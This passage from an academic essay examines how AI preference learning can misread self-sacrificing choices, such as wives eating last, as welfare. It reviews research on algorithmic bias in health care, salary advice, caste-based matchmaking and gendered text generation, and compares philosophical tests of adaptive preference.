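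Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, it is very unlikely that someone always picks the worst action. The assumption is less useful for separating welfare from duty, because following a household rule without thinking is also a sensible way to save time and attention.

More recent work assumes that people are learning to act well, rather than that they already do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that observes someone whose choices are poor at first and improve over time. They prove that some methods can recover the person's preferences in some settings, and that no method can in others. A woman who has never been able to eat a full plate of food has had no chance to learn this way, so her choices may not improve however long the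 system observes her.

### Circumstances that affect both the choice and the answer

Combining records from many people introduces a different error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts using a chatbot, who ask about more specialised topics than other people do and also prefer answers full of technical detail. If a learner doesn't know who the experts are, it may infer that everyone who asks about a rare disease, including a frightened patient, wants jargon. The user's circumstances influence both the comparison she faces and the answer she prefers, which statisticians call confounding.

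Households could produce the same pattern. Suppose wives without an income are usually short of food in the evening and give some of theirs away 90 per cent of the time, while wives with an income usually have enough and give 50 per cent of the time. A learner that knew how much food there was but not who had an income would estimate that giving is worth 2.2 more than keeping when food is short and the same as keeping when it is plentiful. It might infer that hardship makes women generous and predict that a wife with an income would also give 90 per cent of the time if food ran short. That prediction would be a guess, because the learner has hardly any records of wives with an income facing a shortage.

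Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters for chatbots. They used pairs of answers that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness, with added labels for how each pair would compare by the other standard. In the most extreme training data, the type of prompt always matched the rater's standard. All three models did well on new examples that kept this match, but when the prompt and standard didn't match, they were right just under 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy improved as more mismatched examples were added to the training data, and a better model design also helped. However, all the models received a label for the rater's standard, whereas a household record may contain no label for which wives are dependent.

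A related experiment shows why ordinary testing could miss the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On examples where the two qualities tended to conflict, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. In many households, feeding others and obeying the rules also go together almost every evening. A learner could predict a woman's choices on those evenings well and still be wrong about what she would do if the rules changed.

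Randomising the comparisons that people face removes this kind of confounding, as Field and colleagues did by assigning at random which villages would pay women directly. But randomisation only makes the estimated difference in utility accurate. For the woman at the start, that difference is still 2.2, the sum of welfare and role pressure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people to explain their choices, which would give more direct evidence of motives, though people in her position may not feel able to answer freely.

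Another approach is to include the circumstances in the model. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, warns against a "revealed preference fallacy", in which designers treat behaviour as true preference without modelling its context. In the slides' example, an academic's long review of a paper may show expertise or only a free afternoon. The slides suggest adding a term for the reviewer's workload to the usual score. Designers could add a term for role pressure in the same way, but a learner can estimate it only if the pressure varies while the woman's own interest in the food stays the same. Designers would also have to decide which term to count as her welfare, because this can't be determined from the data.

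### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a more basic problem than missing terms. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting, so a preference is a summary that leaves out why someone ranks one thing above another. "She prefers to give" could summarise love, duty or fear, and what would help her depends on which it is. Preferences also depend on other people's expectations and adapt to what is available.

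Some designers would reply that a system should satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works for a woman who doesn't know that small meals are making her tired, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't work when someone has adapted to oppression, because her new preferences may be neither better nor worse informed than her old ones. If she wanted a full plate at twenty and doesn't want one at forty, a system that aims only to satisfy preferences has no basis for choosing between the two. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that an AI system may satisfy wants it helped to create or narrow.

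Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, for example by not presuming to know what a person values. The people affected should negotiate what that standard requires. Preferences would then be evidence of what matters rather than the goal itself.

A difficulty with the proposal is that people who enforce "wives eat last" also see it as a standard that suits a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, and they want the agreement to be fair as well as mutually beneficial. But in Sen's account of the household, people with little to fall back on do badly in negotiations, so somebody must first judge what a fair starting point would be. Their criticism of preferences is more persuasive than their alternative, and it shows that designers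 must define welfare before they try to measure it.

Choices may still be useful evidence. The best defence of preference learning is that its errors come from crude models, and that a learner with a better account of motives and constraints could interpret the same behaviour correctly. Economists and psychologists routinely infer motives by changing the options people have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves discuss models in which a person's utility includes a weight on other people's utility, though they regard these as only a partial solution.

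*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows what separating concern for others from personal benefit would require. It divides each agent's reward into an intrinsic part and a level of altruism. It finds that watching an agent in a single group is not enough to recover the intrinsic part, even if the level of altruism is already known. Watching the agent in several groups can be enough, and when it is, not knowing the level of altruism adds no ambiguity. For the woman, this would mean observing her at meals with her in-laws, with her sister and with her own parents, because her appetite stays much the same while the people she might care about change.

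*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares models of how people share money or other payoffs and concludes that giving alone is unreliable evidence of altruism. People who feel guilty about having more than others can behave much like altruists. Most participants appeared to combine strong self-interest with weak altruism, and a model with a large role for guilt fitted such people's choices better. Varying the payoffs helped separate altruism from comparisons with others. The woman's meals already provide some of this variation. If she has less food than everyone else and still gives some away, guilt about having more can't be her reason.

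The altruism model has one term for an agent's own reward and one for concern about others, but none for role pressure, such as fear or duty. Suppose the woman gives most of her food to her mother-in-law out of fear, and shares equally with her sister. The model would probably assign her more concern for her mother-in-law than for her sister. Adding a term for pressure would help only if the learner also had data from meals she ate with the same people under less pressure.

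The defence therefore succeeds only under demanding conditions. The learner needs data on choices made under different constraints, its designers must know how those constraints differed, and it needs some evidence about welfare that doesn't come from choices, such as the woman's weight. If it has only the record of her ordinary meals, it can infer that she has a strong tendency to give food away, but it should not estimate her welfare.

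## How acting on the estimate can deepen the inequality

An agency that takes a woman's habit of giving food away as a measure of her welfare may send her less food, and the smaller delivery may change what she asks for next time. Sen's feedback transmission already works this way inside a family, where one unequal arrangement weakens a person's position in the next. An automated system could add to the inequality in four ways:

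- It gives less to people who ask for less.
- It advises people to do what their role already expects of them.
- Its outputs make the role look normal to everyone else.
- People make new choices under the influence of those outputs, and developers train the next version on those choices.

A food-distribution program can do the first without giving advice, and a chatbot can do the second without distributing anything. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

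### Giving less to those who ask for less

Suppose a charity's software divides ten units of food a month between a wife and husband in proportion to what each claims. They start with 5 each. Every month he claims as much as he last received. She claims 90 per cent of what she last received, because she thinks a wife shouldn't ask for too much. In the first month she claims 4.5 and he claims 5, so she gets 10 × 4.5/9.5, or about 4.7.

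Each month multiplies the ratio of her share to his by 0.9, so after n months her share is 10 × 0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ), which is 2.6 after ten months and 1.1 after twenty. She always claims at least nine tenths of what she last had, so no single claim looks like much of a sacrifice.

After the tenth month, a nurse tells her that she needs 5 units, and from then on she claims 5 whatever she last received.

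| Month | Her claim | His claim | Her share | His share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 13 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The decline stops at once and her share climbs back towards 5. If she had claimed 5 from the start, her share would never have fallen. But a constant claim doesn't guarantee her enough, because under this rule her share settles at whatever she keeps claiming, so if she always claimed 3, she would end up with 3.

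The argument therefore holds only if the software sets shares according to their claims, with no minimum share and no other evidence of need. Her claims must also fall when her share falls, and she must reduce them by more than he reduces his. If both of them claimed 90 per cent of what they last received, they would keep 5 each.

Her claims must also depend almost entirely on her last share. If she claimed 90 per cent of the midpoint between her last share and a constant need of 5, the decline would stop at about 4.1. This condition is probably the hardest to meet. The Germans whom Clark and colleagues tracked as they fell into poverty showed little sign of getting used to it, and people who remember having more may go on claiming more. But someone who has expected little since childhood would claim too little from the first month, and her share might not decline any further.

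The best-documented case of a system treating low use as low need comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicts how much each patient's care will cost. It didn't use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients.

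The scores were much less accurate about illness. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they received lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

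This is a historical analogy for the woman's case, but the patients weren't giving up care for someone else's benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may explain the lower spending. A mother who misses an appointment to look after her children comes closest to the woman who eats last, but the study doesn't show how common such cases were.

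The study also does not show a decline over time. Programmes of this kind tend to increase spending on primary care and prevent expensive emergencies, so leaving a patient out could raise or lower her next score.

The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to make the software predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent. Like the nurse's advice in the example, the change brought in evidence of need that didn't depend on how much care people had used before.

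### Advice that fits the role

A system can also influence what people ask for. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested the advice that language models give to people negotiating a job offer. In the main experiment they sent 80,000 queries to four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each query described a candidate, and only the first name and pronouns indicated whether the candidate was a man or a woman. The models had to recommend a salary and then rank 25 terms the candidate might negotiate.

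All four models recommended higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude and averaged $5,820. In an earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended questions, in which the candidates stated their gender, the gap was $2,408.

The models' rankings also differed by gender. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, compared with 2.26 times for parental leave and only 0.61 times for company shares. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a family's breadwinner and which with its caregiver. The models' rankings followed these associations closely, with a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value, although no candidate had mentioned having a family.

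Older models showed similar differences. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had four models advise users on what salary to request for a job in Denver, answering with a single dollar figure. Users stated their gender, ethnicity or migrant status, for example "I am a female". The recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between such users. A developer who ran only a multiple-choice knowledge test would have missed the problem. When the researchers assigned the same identities to models taking such a test, only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly, and only 2 did after a correction for the number of tests.

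Born and colleagues argue that it is discrimination to apply a group average to someone who has said nothing about herself, even if women do care more about flexible hours on average and advice based on that guess would suit many of them. They add that workplaces and expected duties at home help shape the average. In research they cite, the difference between men's and women's stated preferences shrank once people saw what family-friendly terms would cost them in long-term pay.

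The defence is weaker for salaries, because it is hard to see what preference a woman would satisfy by asking for less money for the same job. Asking for less might be prudent if employers penalise women who ask for more, but then the model is helping her adjust to the penalty, much as the daughter-in-law takes a small plate to avoid reproaches.

These experiments come close to testing the worry about role-based advice, but they concern American professionals, and nobody in them gave anything up. The models responded to a name or a stated identity, not to a record of a woman's past choices. Born and colleagues can't tell whether the differences came from the models' original training text, later training on people's ratings, or something else. They also didn't test whether anyone follows the advice.

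Caste produces a comparable pattern in advice about marriage. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 anonymous profiles from an Indian matrimonial website and varied the caste and income in each. They asked versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and BharatGPT to rate the profiles from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The models were asked to take the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who "is open to love but comes from a traditional family".

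Average ratings for matches within a caste were up to about 30 per cent higher than those for matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and the models lowered them further for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the hierarchy. Ratings differed most by caste in Gemini and hardly at all in Qwen. BharatGPT, which its developers adapted for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

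The wording of the prompt matters because a traditional family often would object to a match with another caste. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5 per cent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a low rating for social acceptance may be an accurate prediction. It would become harmful if a matchmaking service used it to decide which profiles people see. Two people who didn't care about caste might then never meet, and the service would keep recording few marriages between castes.

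### Making the role look normal

A system's outputs can affect people who never asked it for advice. A woman may think of housework as her job partly because every description of a woman's day contains it. A system that produces a great deal of text could help keep this idea part of what Agarwal calls doxa, the beliefs that nobody questions.

In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) generated 100,800 short texts in ten South Asian languages with mT0-xxl, an older open model. They varied the religion, gender, marital status and number of children of the person each text was about. The sharpest difference was in to-do lists, which were associated with words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife" for women and weakly associated with "responsibility" for men. Asking the model to remove bias from its own texts, even with detailed instructions, made little difference in the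 Dravidian languages of southern India and no notable difference in the Indo-Aryan languages.

The researchers translated the texts into English and counted words from a list they had compiled. This method can't distinguish a text that approves of a woman's housework from one that merely mentions it. But if a woman asks for help planning her day and receives a list of chores, the list implies that chores are her duty, even if it doesn't say so.

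A model can also make some groups look normal by leaving others out. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Dominant castes and religions appeared far more often than their share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced this bias only sometimes. Seth and colleagues call the pattern winner-take-all because a group that is somewhat more common in the training text may take up nearly all of the stories. They inferred this link to the training text, since they couldn't inspect the text OpenAI used.

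The stories are further from the woman's case than the to-do lists are, because they show whose weddings a model treats as typical but not who cooks at them. Neither experiment measured what readers came to believe. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Williams-Ceci and colleagues which reports that biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues, so an effect on beliefs about family roles is plausible. Any such effect might be small in a household where everyone already believes that wives eat last.

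### Training on choices the system has influenced

Suppose a meal-planning app starts with no suggestions, and 60 per cent of wives choose a small portion. Its developers conclude that wives prefer small portions, so they make the app suggest them. Half of the wives who would have chosen a full portion accept the suggestion, so 80 per cent now choose a small one. If the developers train the next version on these choices, they will conclude that the preference is even stronger than they had thought.

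What happens next depends on whether the suggestion changed what the wives want. If those who accepted it would still choose a full portion without it, the figure stays at 80 per cent, and the data are misleading but don't get worse. If accepting a small portion makes them want one, and half of the remaining wives switch each month, the figure rises to 90 and then 95 per cent. The developers could detect the problem in the first case by withholding the suggestion from some wives for a month, but in the second case this would make little difference once nearly all the wives had come to want small portions.

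Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that such changes are a normal part of using technology. On their view, people form preferences by acting and using tools, so a system that learns their preferences also helps form them. Designers should then ask what makes an influence acceptable, such as whether people would endorse the change on reflection.

The paper is mainly conceptual, but it reviews research finding that after people choose between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. So a wife who has never thought about how much she would like to eat may be more open to the app's influence than one who has.

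Preferences also shift for other reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. People changed their answers to the repeated questions about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. The study wasn't about AI influence, so some such change is likely without it. If wives asked for slightly less after two weeks with an app, a researcher would need to compare them with a similar group without the app before blaming it.

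Some people contribute no choices at all. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) found that people who don't use language models were 60 per cent more likely than users to name caregiving among their three most important tasks. One mother described keeping everybody happy as "your main focus in life". If developers decide what to improve based on users' requests, they will hear less from people like her, and the product may give her little reason to start using it.

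Even accurate data go out of date. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks what would have happened if researchers at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College had built powerful AI and given it the moral views of their time. People today would find its values repressive, and continuing to use it would hold them to a consensus they no longer share, a problem Freedman calls value lock-in.

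The proposed remedy is to update the system with little new data. The system first learns a small set of scoring functions from many people's choices and describes each person's preferences as a weighted sum of these functions. Later, new people answer a few questions, and the system estimates only their weights and adds these people to a "jury" of simulated voters that chooses among the AI's possible answers. Freedman demonstrated this with simulated people from different centuries.

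But the scoring functions stay fixed. If nobody in the original data gave weight to a wife's own share of the food, the functions may be unable to express a later demand for it in any combination. Updating also treats newer preferences as the better guide. In the ten-unit example, a system that kept using the couple's first claims would have given the wife about 4.7 units, while one that updated every month lowered her share to 2.6 as her claims fell. The Dartmouth researchers' views were too old to be a good guide, but the wife's first claim was closer to what she needed than her next nine, so a designer has to know why preferences changed before deciding whether to follow them.

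None of these studies shows the whole feedback loop for self-sacrificing choices. That would require evidence that a system responded to a woman's small claim, that its response reduced her next claim, and that she became worse off as a result. A researcher could test for this by randomly assigning women to either a system that follows their claims or a fixed allocation, then comparing their later claims and nutrition. There is good evidence that systems can wrongly treat low use as low need and that models give role-based advice, but the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

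### Helping people ask for more

A chatbot could also help reduce the inequality. A woman who can use a phone privately might ask it what others earn for the same work, or whether her wages can go into her own account, without her in-laws hearing the question. The government programme near Mahabubnagar seems to have raised women's demands partly by giving them this kind of information. Born and colleagues suggest that developers could use personalisation to counteract stereotypes, though they haven't tested this.

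Their experiments also don't show whether biased advice is worse than none, because they compared advice for women with advice for men, not women who had advice with women who had none. Suppose that without advice a woman would ask for $90,000 and a man for $100,000. If a chatbot persuades her to ask for $110,000 and him to ask for $113,000, its advice is biased, but the gap between them falls from $10,000 to $3,000. Biased advice would be most likely to narrow the gap if women currently have less access to good advice than men do.

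But encouraging people to claim more doesn't correct a system that allocates food according to claims. If the wife in the ten-unit example claimed 10 per cent more each month than she had received the month before, she would have 7.2 units after ten months and her husband would have 2.8, even though neither person's hunger had changed. The charity would still need to find out how much food each of them needs.

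## How to tell a genuine commitment from a subordinated choice

A charity can't tell from body weights alone whether it should try to change how a family eats. If a woman eats little because of a conviction that is really her own, outsiders have reason to leave it alone. They have less reason to do so if her choice is subordinated, meaning that it gives little importance to her own welfare because of deprivation or a role she had no fair chance to refuse. Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing the two, often as rival definitions of adaptive preference.

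The tests don't measure welfare. They concern how far other people should treat a choice as the person's own. It is easiest to compare them on the same four people, all of them invented:

- A wife eats last because her in-laws would punish her for filling her plate. She would take a full plate if it were safe.
- Another wife eats last and defends the custom. She grew up with it, knows that small meals have made her anaemic, and teaches her daughters to eat last too.
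- A nun fasts. She joined her order at thirty, after working as a teacher, and she could eat more or leave without any penalty.
- An accountant gives up her career to care for her disabled son, because no school or carer nearby can look after him properly. She doesn't regret it, but she would work part-time if she could find good care.

The two wives and the nun eat equally little and are equally anaemic. In Sen's sense, the second wife may well be acting from commitment, even if her duty is unfair. Calling a commitment "genuine" adds a requirement, and the tests are attempts to specify it.

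### How the preference arose

Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, narrows this idea of adaptive preference with the example of a teenager who wants to be a great composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, her preference for philosophy over law isn't adaptive. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to rank philosophy above composing, so that she would now turn down a musical career even if she could have one. She must also not have changed her ranking simply because she learned of a drawback to composing, such as that composers have miserable marriages.

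The frightened wife has no adaptive preference by this definition, because she still prefers to eat a full plate in peace. The wife who defends the custom has one only if she came to favour the small plate because she could not have a full one, and would now choose the small plate even if taking a full one carried no penalty.

Enoch thinks such a change is usually irrational in some way. Someone who stops wanting a full plate because the wanting hurts has a reason to get rid of the desire, but she has learned nothing new about the plate. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone offers you money to believe it. But the teenager's new preference is irrational in the same way, and few people would think it less her own. Adaptation to what is available is therefore too broad a test.

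In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew imagines a host who gives a guest an ornament because he admires it. Her family used to punish her whenever she wanted something for herself. She came to want only what others want, because someone who really has the required preferences never reveals the wrong ones by accident. Pettigrew thinks the guest does some wrong in taking the ornament, though less than if he had threatened her.

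Pettigrew contrasts her with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from society and a partner. Through daily attention to the child, Holt comes to value being a parent, and he thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. Punishment leaves people little room to decide what to want. An upbringing that presents only one view leaves them some room, but without the alternatives they would need to consider. Holt had to pay close attention to a child but was otherwise free to decide what to make of the experience.

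On this view, the accountant resembles Holt, and the wife who defends the custom resembles the host. But the view seems to give too much weight to long practice. A wife who has cooked for her family for twenty years has also paid close attention to her children's enjoyment of food, and she may have come to value serving them for that reason. Unlike Holt, who knew what life without children was like, she has never known what it is like to eat a full plate every night. Being forced to attend to one option seems a fair way to acquire a preference only if the person also knows the alternative.

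### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and to act on it. A survey designer could add a condition about information, so that a wife who didn't know why she was always tired would have to reconsider the desire after a nurse explained the cause. This test is attractive because nobody else decides which values she should have.

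The wife who defends the custom passes the test, since she already knows about her anaemia. Enoch takes this to show that the test is inadequate. If a woman starves herself for her husband without inner conflict, he thinks she is less autonomous than a woman who has doubts. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, explains how this lack of inner conflict can come about. A gay man in a strict religious community may first come to prefer relationships with women. He may then come to prefer having that preference, because the community also restricts what sort of person he can be.

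One could reply that if no part of her objects, there is nobody to complain on behalf of. Enoch rejects this reply mainly because he finds it so depressing, but that doesn't quite refute it. A better answer is that people reflect using the values they already have. If the custom gave her those values, she will probably reach the same answer when asked to reflect again, whether or not she ever had a chance to think otherwise.

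Enoch accepts that people can later make a preference their own, perhaps by understanding the injustice that produced it and endorsing the preference anyway, though he doesn't say exactly what this takes. If the wife had lived for some years in a city where couples eat together and then returned to the custom, we would have more reason to take her defence of it at face value.

### Answering to other people

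Some people defer so completely that it is hard to say what they endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two examples. Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife" buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House" takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in any draught. Feminist philosophers disagree about whether such women lack autonomy.

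Andrea Westlund argues in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), that extreme deference undermines "responsibility for self", a disposition to hold oneself answerable to others. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, quotes her requirement that a person be answerable to "external critical perspectives". Suppose a friend asks a wife why she gave up painting. If she can say only that her husband prefers it, and doesn't see why anyone would want a further reason, she seems to lack this disposition. If she says that she paints badly and would rather garden, she seems to have it, even if the friend disagrees.

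An observer can apply this test without first deciding which lives are good or assuming that the woman's real wishes come from a hidden self. Westlund writes in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that she was never strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self.

The frightened wife passes easily, because "they would punish me" is a good reason. That is the right result if the question is whether she is a responsible adult, but passing doesn't make eating last a commitment. The nun passes even if she says she fasts because her abbess told her to, as long as she can explain why she took a vow of obedience and takes objections to it seriously.

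The hardest case is again the wife who defends the custom. If someone points out that her daughters are becoming anaemic too, she may think about it and reply, or she may just repeat that wives eat last. Even a thoughtful reply might not show that the commitment is her own. *The Abnegated Self* discusses people who seem to transfer their agency to another person, or even to an idea. A wife who had done this could give excellent reasons that were entirely her husband's. *Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's approach, argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy. This seems right about the wife, since we can hold her responsible for what she teaches her daughters and still doubt that she had a fair chance to think differently.

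### Basic flourishing and better conditions

Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it meets three criteria, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it by scrutiny and better conditions. Khader deliberately leaves "flourishing" vague so that outsiders have to work out the details with the people concerned. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims.

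Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They may take a choice among bad options for a full statement of what someone wants. They may treat flourishing as a single quantity and overlook a trade-off between its parts, as with a woman who risks HIV because she would lose income and physical safety if she refused her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, as a visitor might after seeing only the nun's thin soup.

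Writers disagree about whether forced trade-offs count as adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis, discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and believes the girl will survive only if she marries a man with money. Khader's classification would include this case, but the thesis argues for reserving the term for psychological traits. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise asks why we should call a preference adaptive if there is nothing wrong with it. The dispute is partly about words, since Khader agrees that outsiders should change the conditions in such cases rather than the preference. But the term matters if it leads an aid worker to offer the mother counselling when she needs food.

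The condition about change is more troublesome, because it relies on a prediction. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still prefer subordination after gaining access to microfinance. If nothing would change such a woman's mind, her preference isn't adaptive by Khader's definition, so the definition might exclude the most thoroughly subordinated women. Khader could reply that a loan is a small improvement and that a larger one might change her preference. This is plausible, given how little loans seem to increase women's control over money. But if we can always demand a larger improvement, no amount of persistence would show that a preference is genuine.

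### Injustice as a cause

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person helped to shape it in the right way. If a woman eats last because living under a social order that wrongs her led her to want to, he argues, she is not really the author of that part of her life, even if she endorses it wholeheartedly. Enoch would see no failure of autonomy if another woman gave her husband the same food out of love, in a society where nobody expected her to. He therefore rejects tests based only on what a person prefers.

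A preference can be someone's own even if there is injustice in its background. A man whose kidnapper locks him in a room with a piano may come to love playing, and Enoch thinks this preference is fully his own because the injustice of the kidnapping has little to do with it. He gives no precise rule for excluding such cases, but he treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. He suggests that a preference may still be autonomous if injustice and something else would each have been enough to produce it. So if the wife's love for her son would have led her to eat last even without the custom, her choice might be her own.

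In one of Pettigrew's counterexamples, a gay man in a violently homophobic society values self-sufficiency but can't overcome the persecution alone, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. In time he comes to prefer working with others, and would now choose it even if he could succeed on his own. Oppression produced this preference directly, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous. His later post suggests an explanation. The man seems to have learned to value collective work by doing it, much as Holt learned to value being a parent. The case suggests that we need to know both whether an injustice led to a preference and how it did so.

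Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's criterion may be circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and each sex might come to want what it gets. If the women's preferences are their own, the society looks fair, since everyone's preferences are satisfied. But on Enoch's view, we can't say whether the women's preferences are their own until we know whether the society is fair.

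The objection is convincing for mild cases, but not for the two wives. Denying someone food and punishing her for asking are unjust whatever she prefers, and Enoch says we can usually rely on such clear examples. The accountant's case is less clear, because people disagree about whether her town wrongs her by not providing care or simply can't afford it. If everyone also assumed that she, not her husband, would stop working, we would need to know how much that assumption influenced her choice compared with her love for her son.

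### Giving up a central capability

Nussbaum assesses preferences against a list of central capabilities, though she admits that the list includes things many women haven't wanted for themselves. According to Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), Nussbaum never states exactly when a preference counts as adaptive. Terlazzo reconstructs a broad version of the test, in which a preference is adaptive if it reflects a failure to recognise the value of something on the list. Nussbaum's examples suggest a narrower version, in which unjust deprivation must also have caused that failure.

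The best argument for using a list is that good health and enough food are useful in almost any life, so we have reason to be suspicious when someone sees no value in them for herself. The list consists of opportunities, so the nun meets its standard because she could eat more if she wished. Neither wife has that opportunity, and the accountant can't pursue her career without leaving her son in poor care.

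But if the nun thinks that health has no value, the broad version wrongly classifies her preference as adaptive, although she knew other ways of living and remains free to leave. The narrower version avoids this mistake, but it relies on injustice as a cause and so has the same difficulties as Enoch's proposal.

### The four people compared

The table applies Pettigrew's version of the first test and the narrower version of the last.

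| Test | Wife who eats last from fear | Wife who defends the custom | Nun who fasts | Accountant who leaves her career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the preference arose | Her preference hasn't adapted | Subordinated | Genuine | Genuine |
| Endorsement with information | She rejects the arrangement | Genuine | Genuine | She endorses the care but not the lack of help |
| Answering to others | Passes, giving fear as her reason | Depends on how she treats objections | Genuine | Genuine |
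| Flourishing and better conditions | A forced choice | Subordinated, if better conditions might change her mind | Genuine | A forced trade-off |
| Injustice as a cause | Her own choice among unjust options | Subordinated | Genuine | Probably her own, from limited options |
| A central capability | Missing, though she values it | Missing, and she undervalues it | She has it and chooses not to use it | Partly missing, though she values it |

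The frightened wife is hard to classify because most of the tests examine preferences, and hers are ordinary. She takes less food because she fears what will happen if she fills her plate. Enoch argues that choosing the best of several bad options doesn't amount to consenting to have only those options. An observer should therefore find out what a woman's options are before theorizing about her psychology.

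The results for the wife who defends the custom differ because philosophers disagree about whether a person can be wrong about her own life in a way she couldn't discover by thinking about it. Those who doubt this will rely on endorsement or answerability, which concern her present attitudes. Those who accept it will also look at how she came to have those attitudes, or at what she is giving up. The second view is more convincing here because she has never had a chance to live by another rule. This is a reason to doubt that her defence settles the matter, but it doesn't prove that she would abandon the custom if she had that chance.

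The tests agree about the nun largely because the example gives her a fair choice. If her parents had sent her to the convent at twelve because they couldn't afford a dowry, she might fast in exactly the same way and for the same reasons, but the tests that consider her history could give the opposite answer. The accountant's decision needs two labels, because her devotion to her son looks like a genuine commitment, while her complete withdrawal from work depends on the lack of available care.

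### Whether the diagnosis is usually wrong

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, accepts that adaptive preferences exist but thinks they are much less common than the literature suggests. She distinguishes a desire, which critics such as Nussbaum treat as a felt craving, from a preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another when properly informed. A dieter who no longer craves cheese still prefers it to tofu, and would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight.

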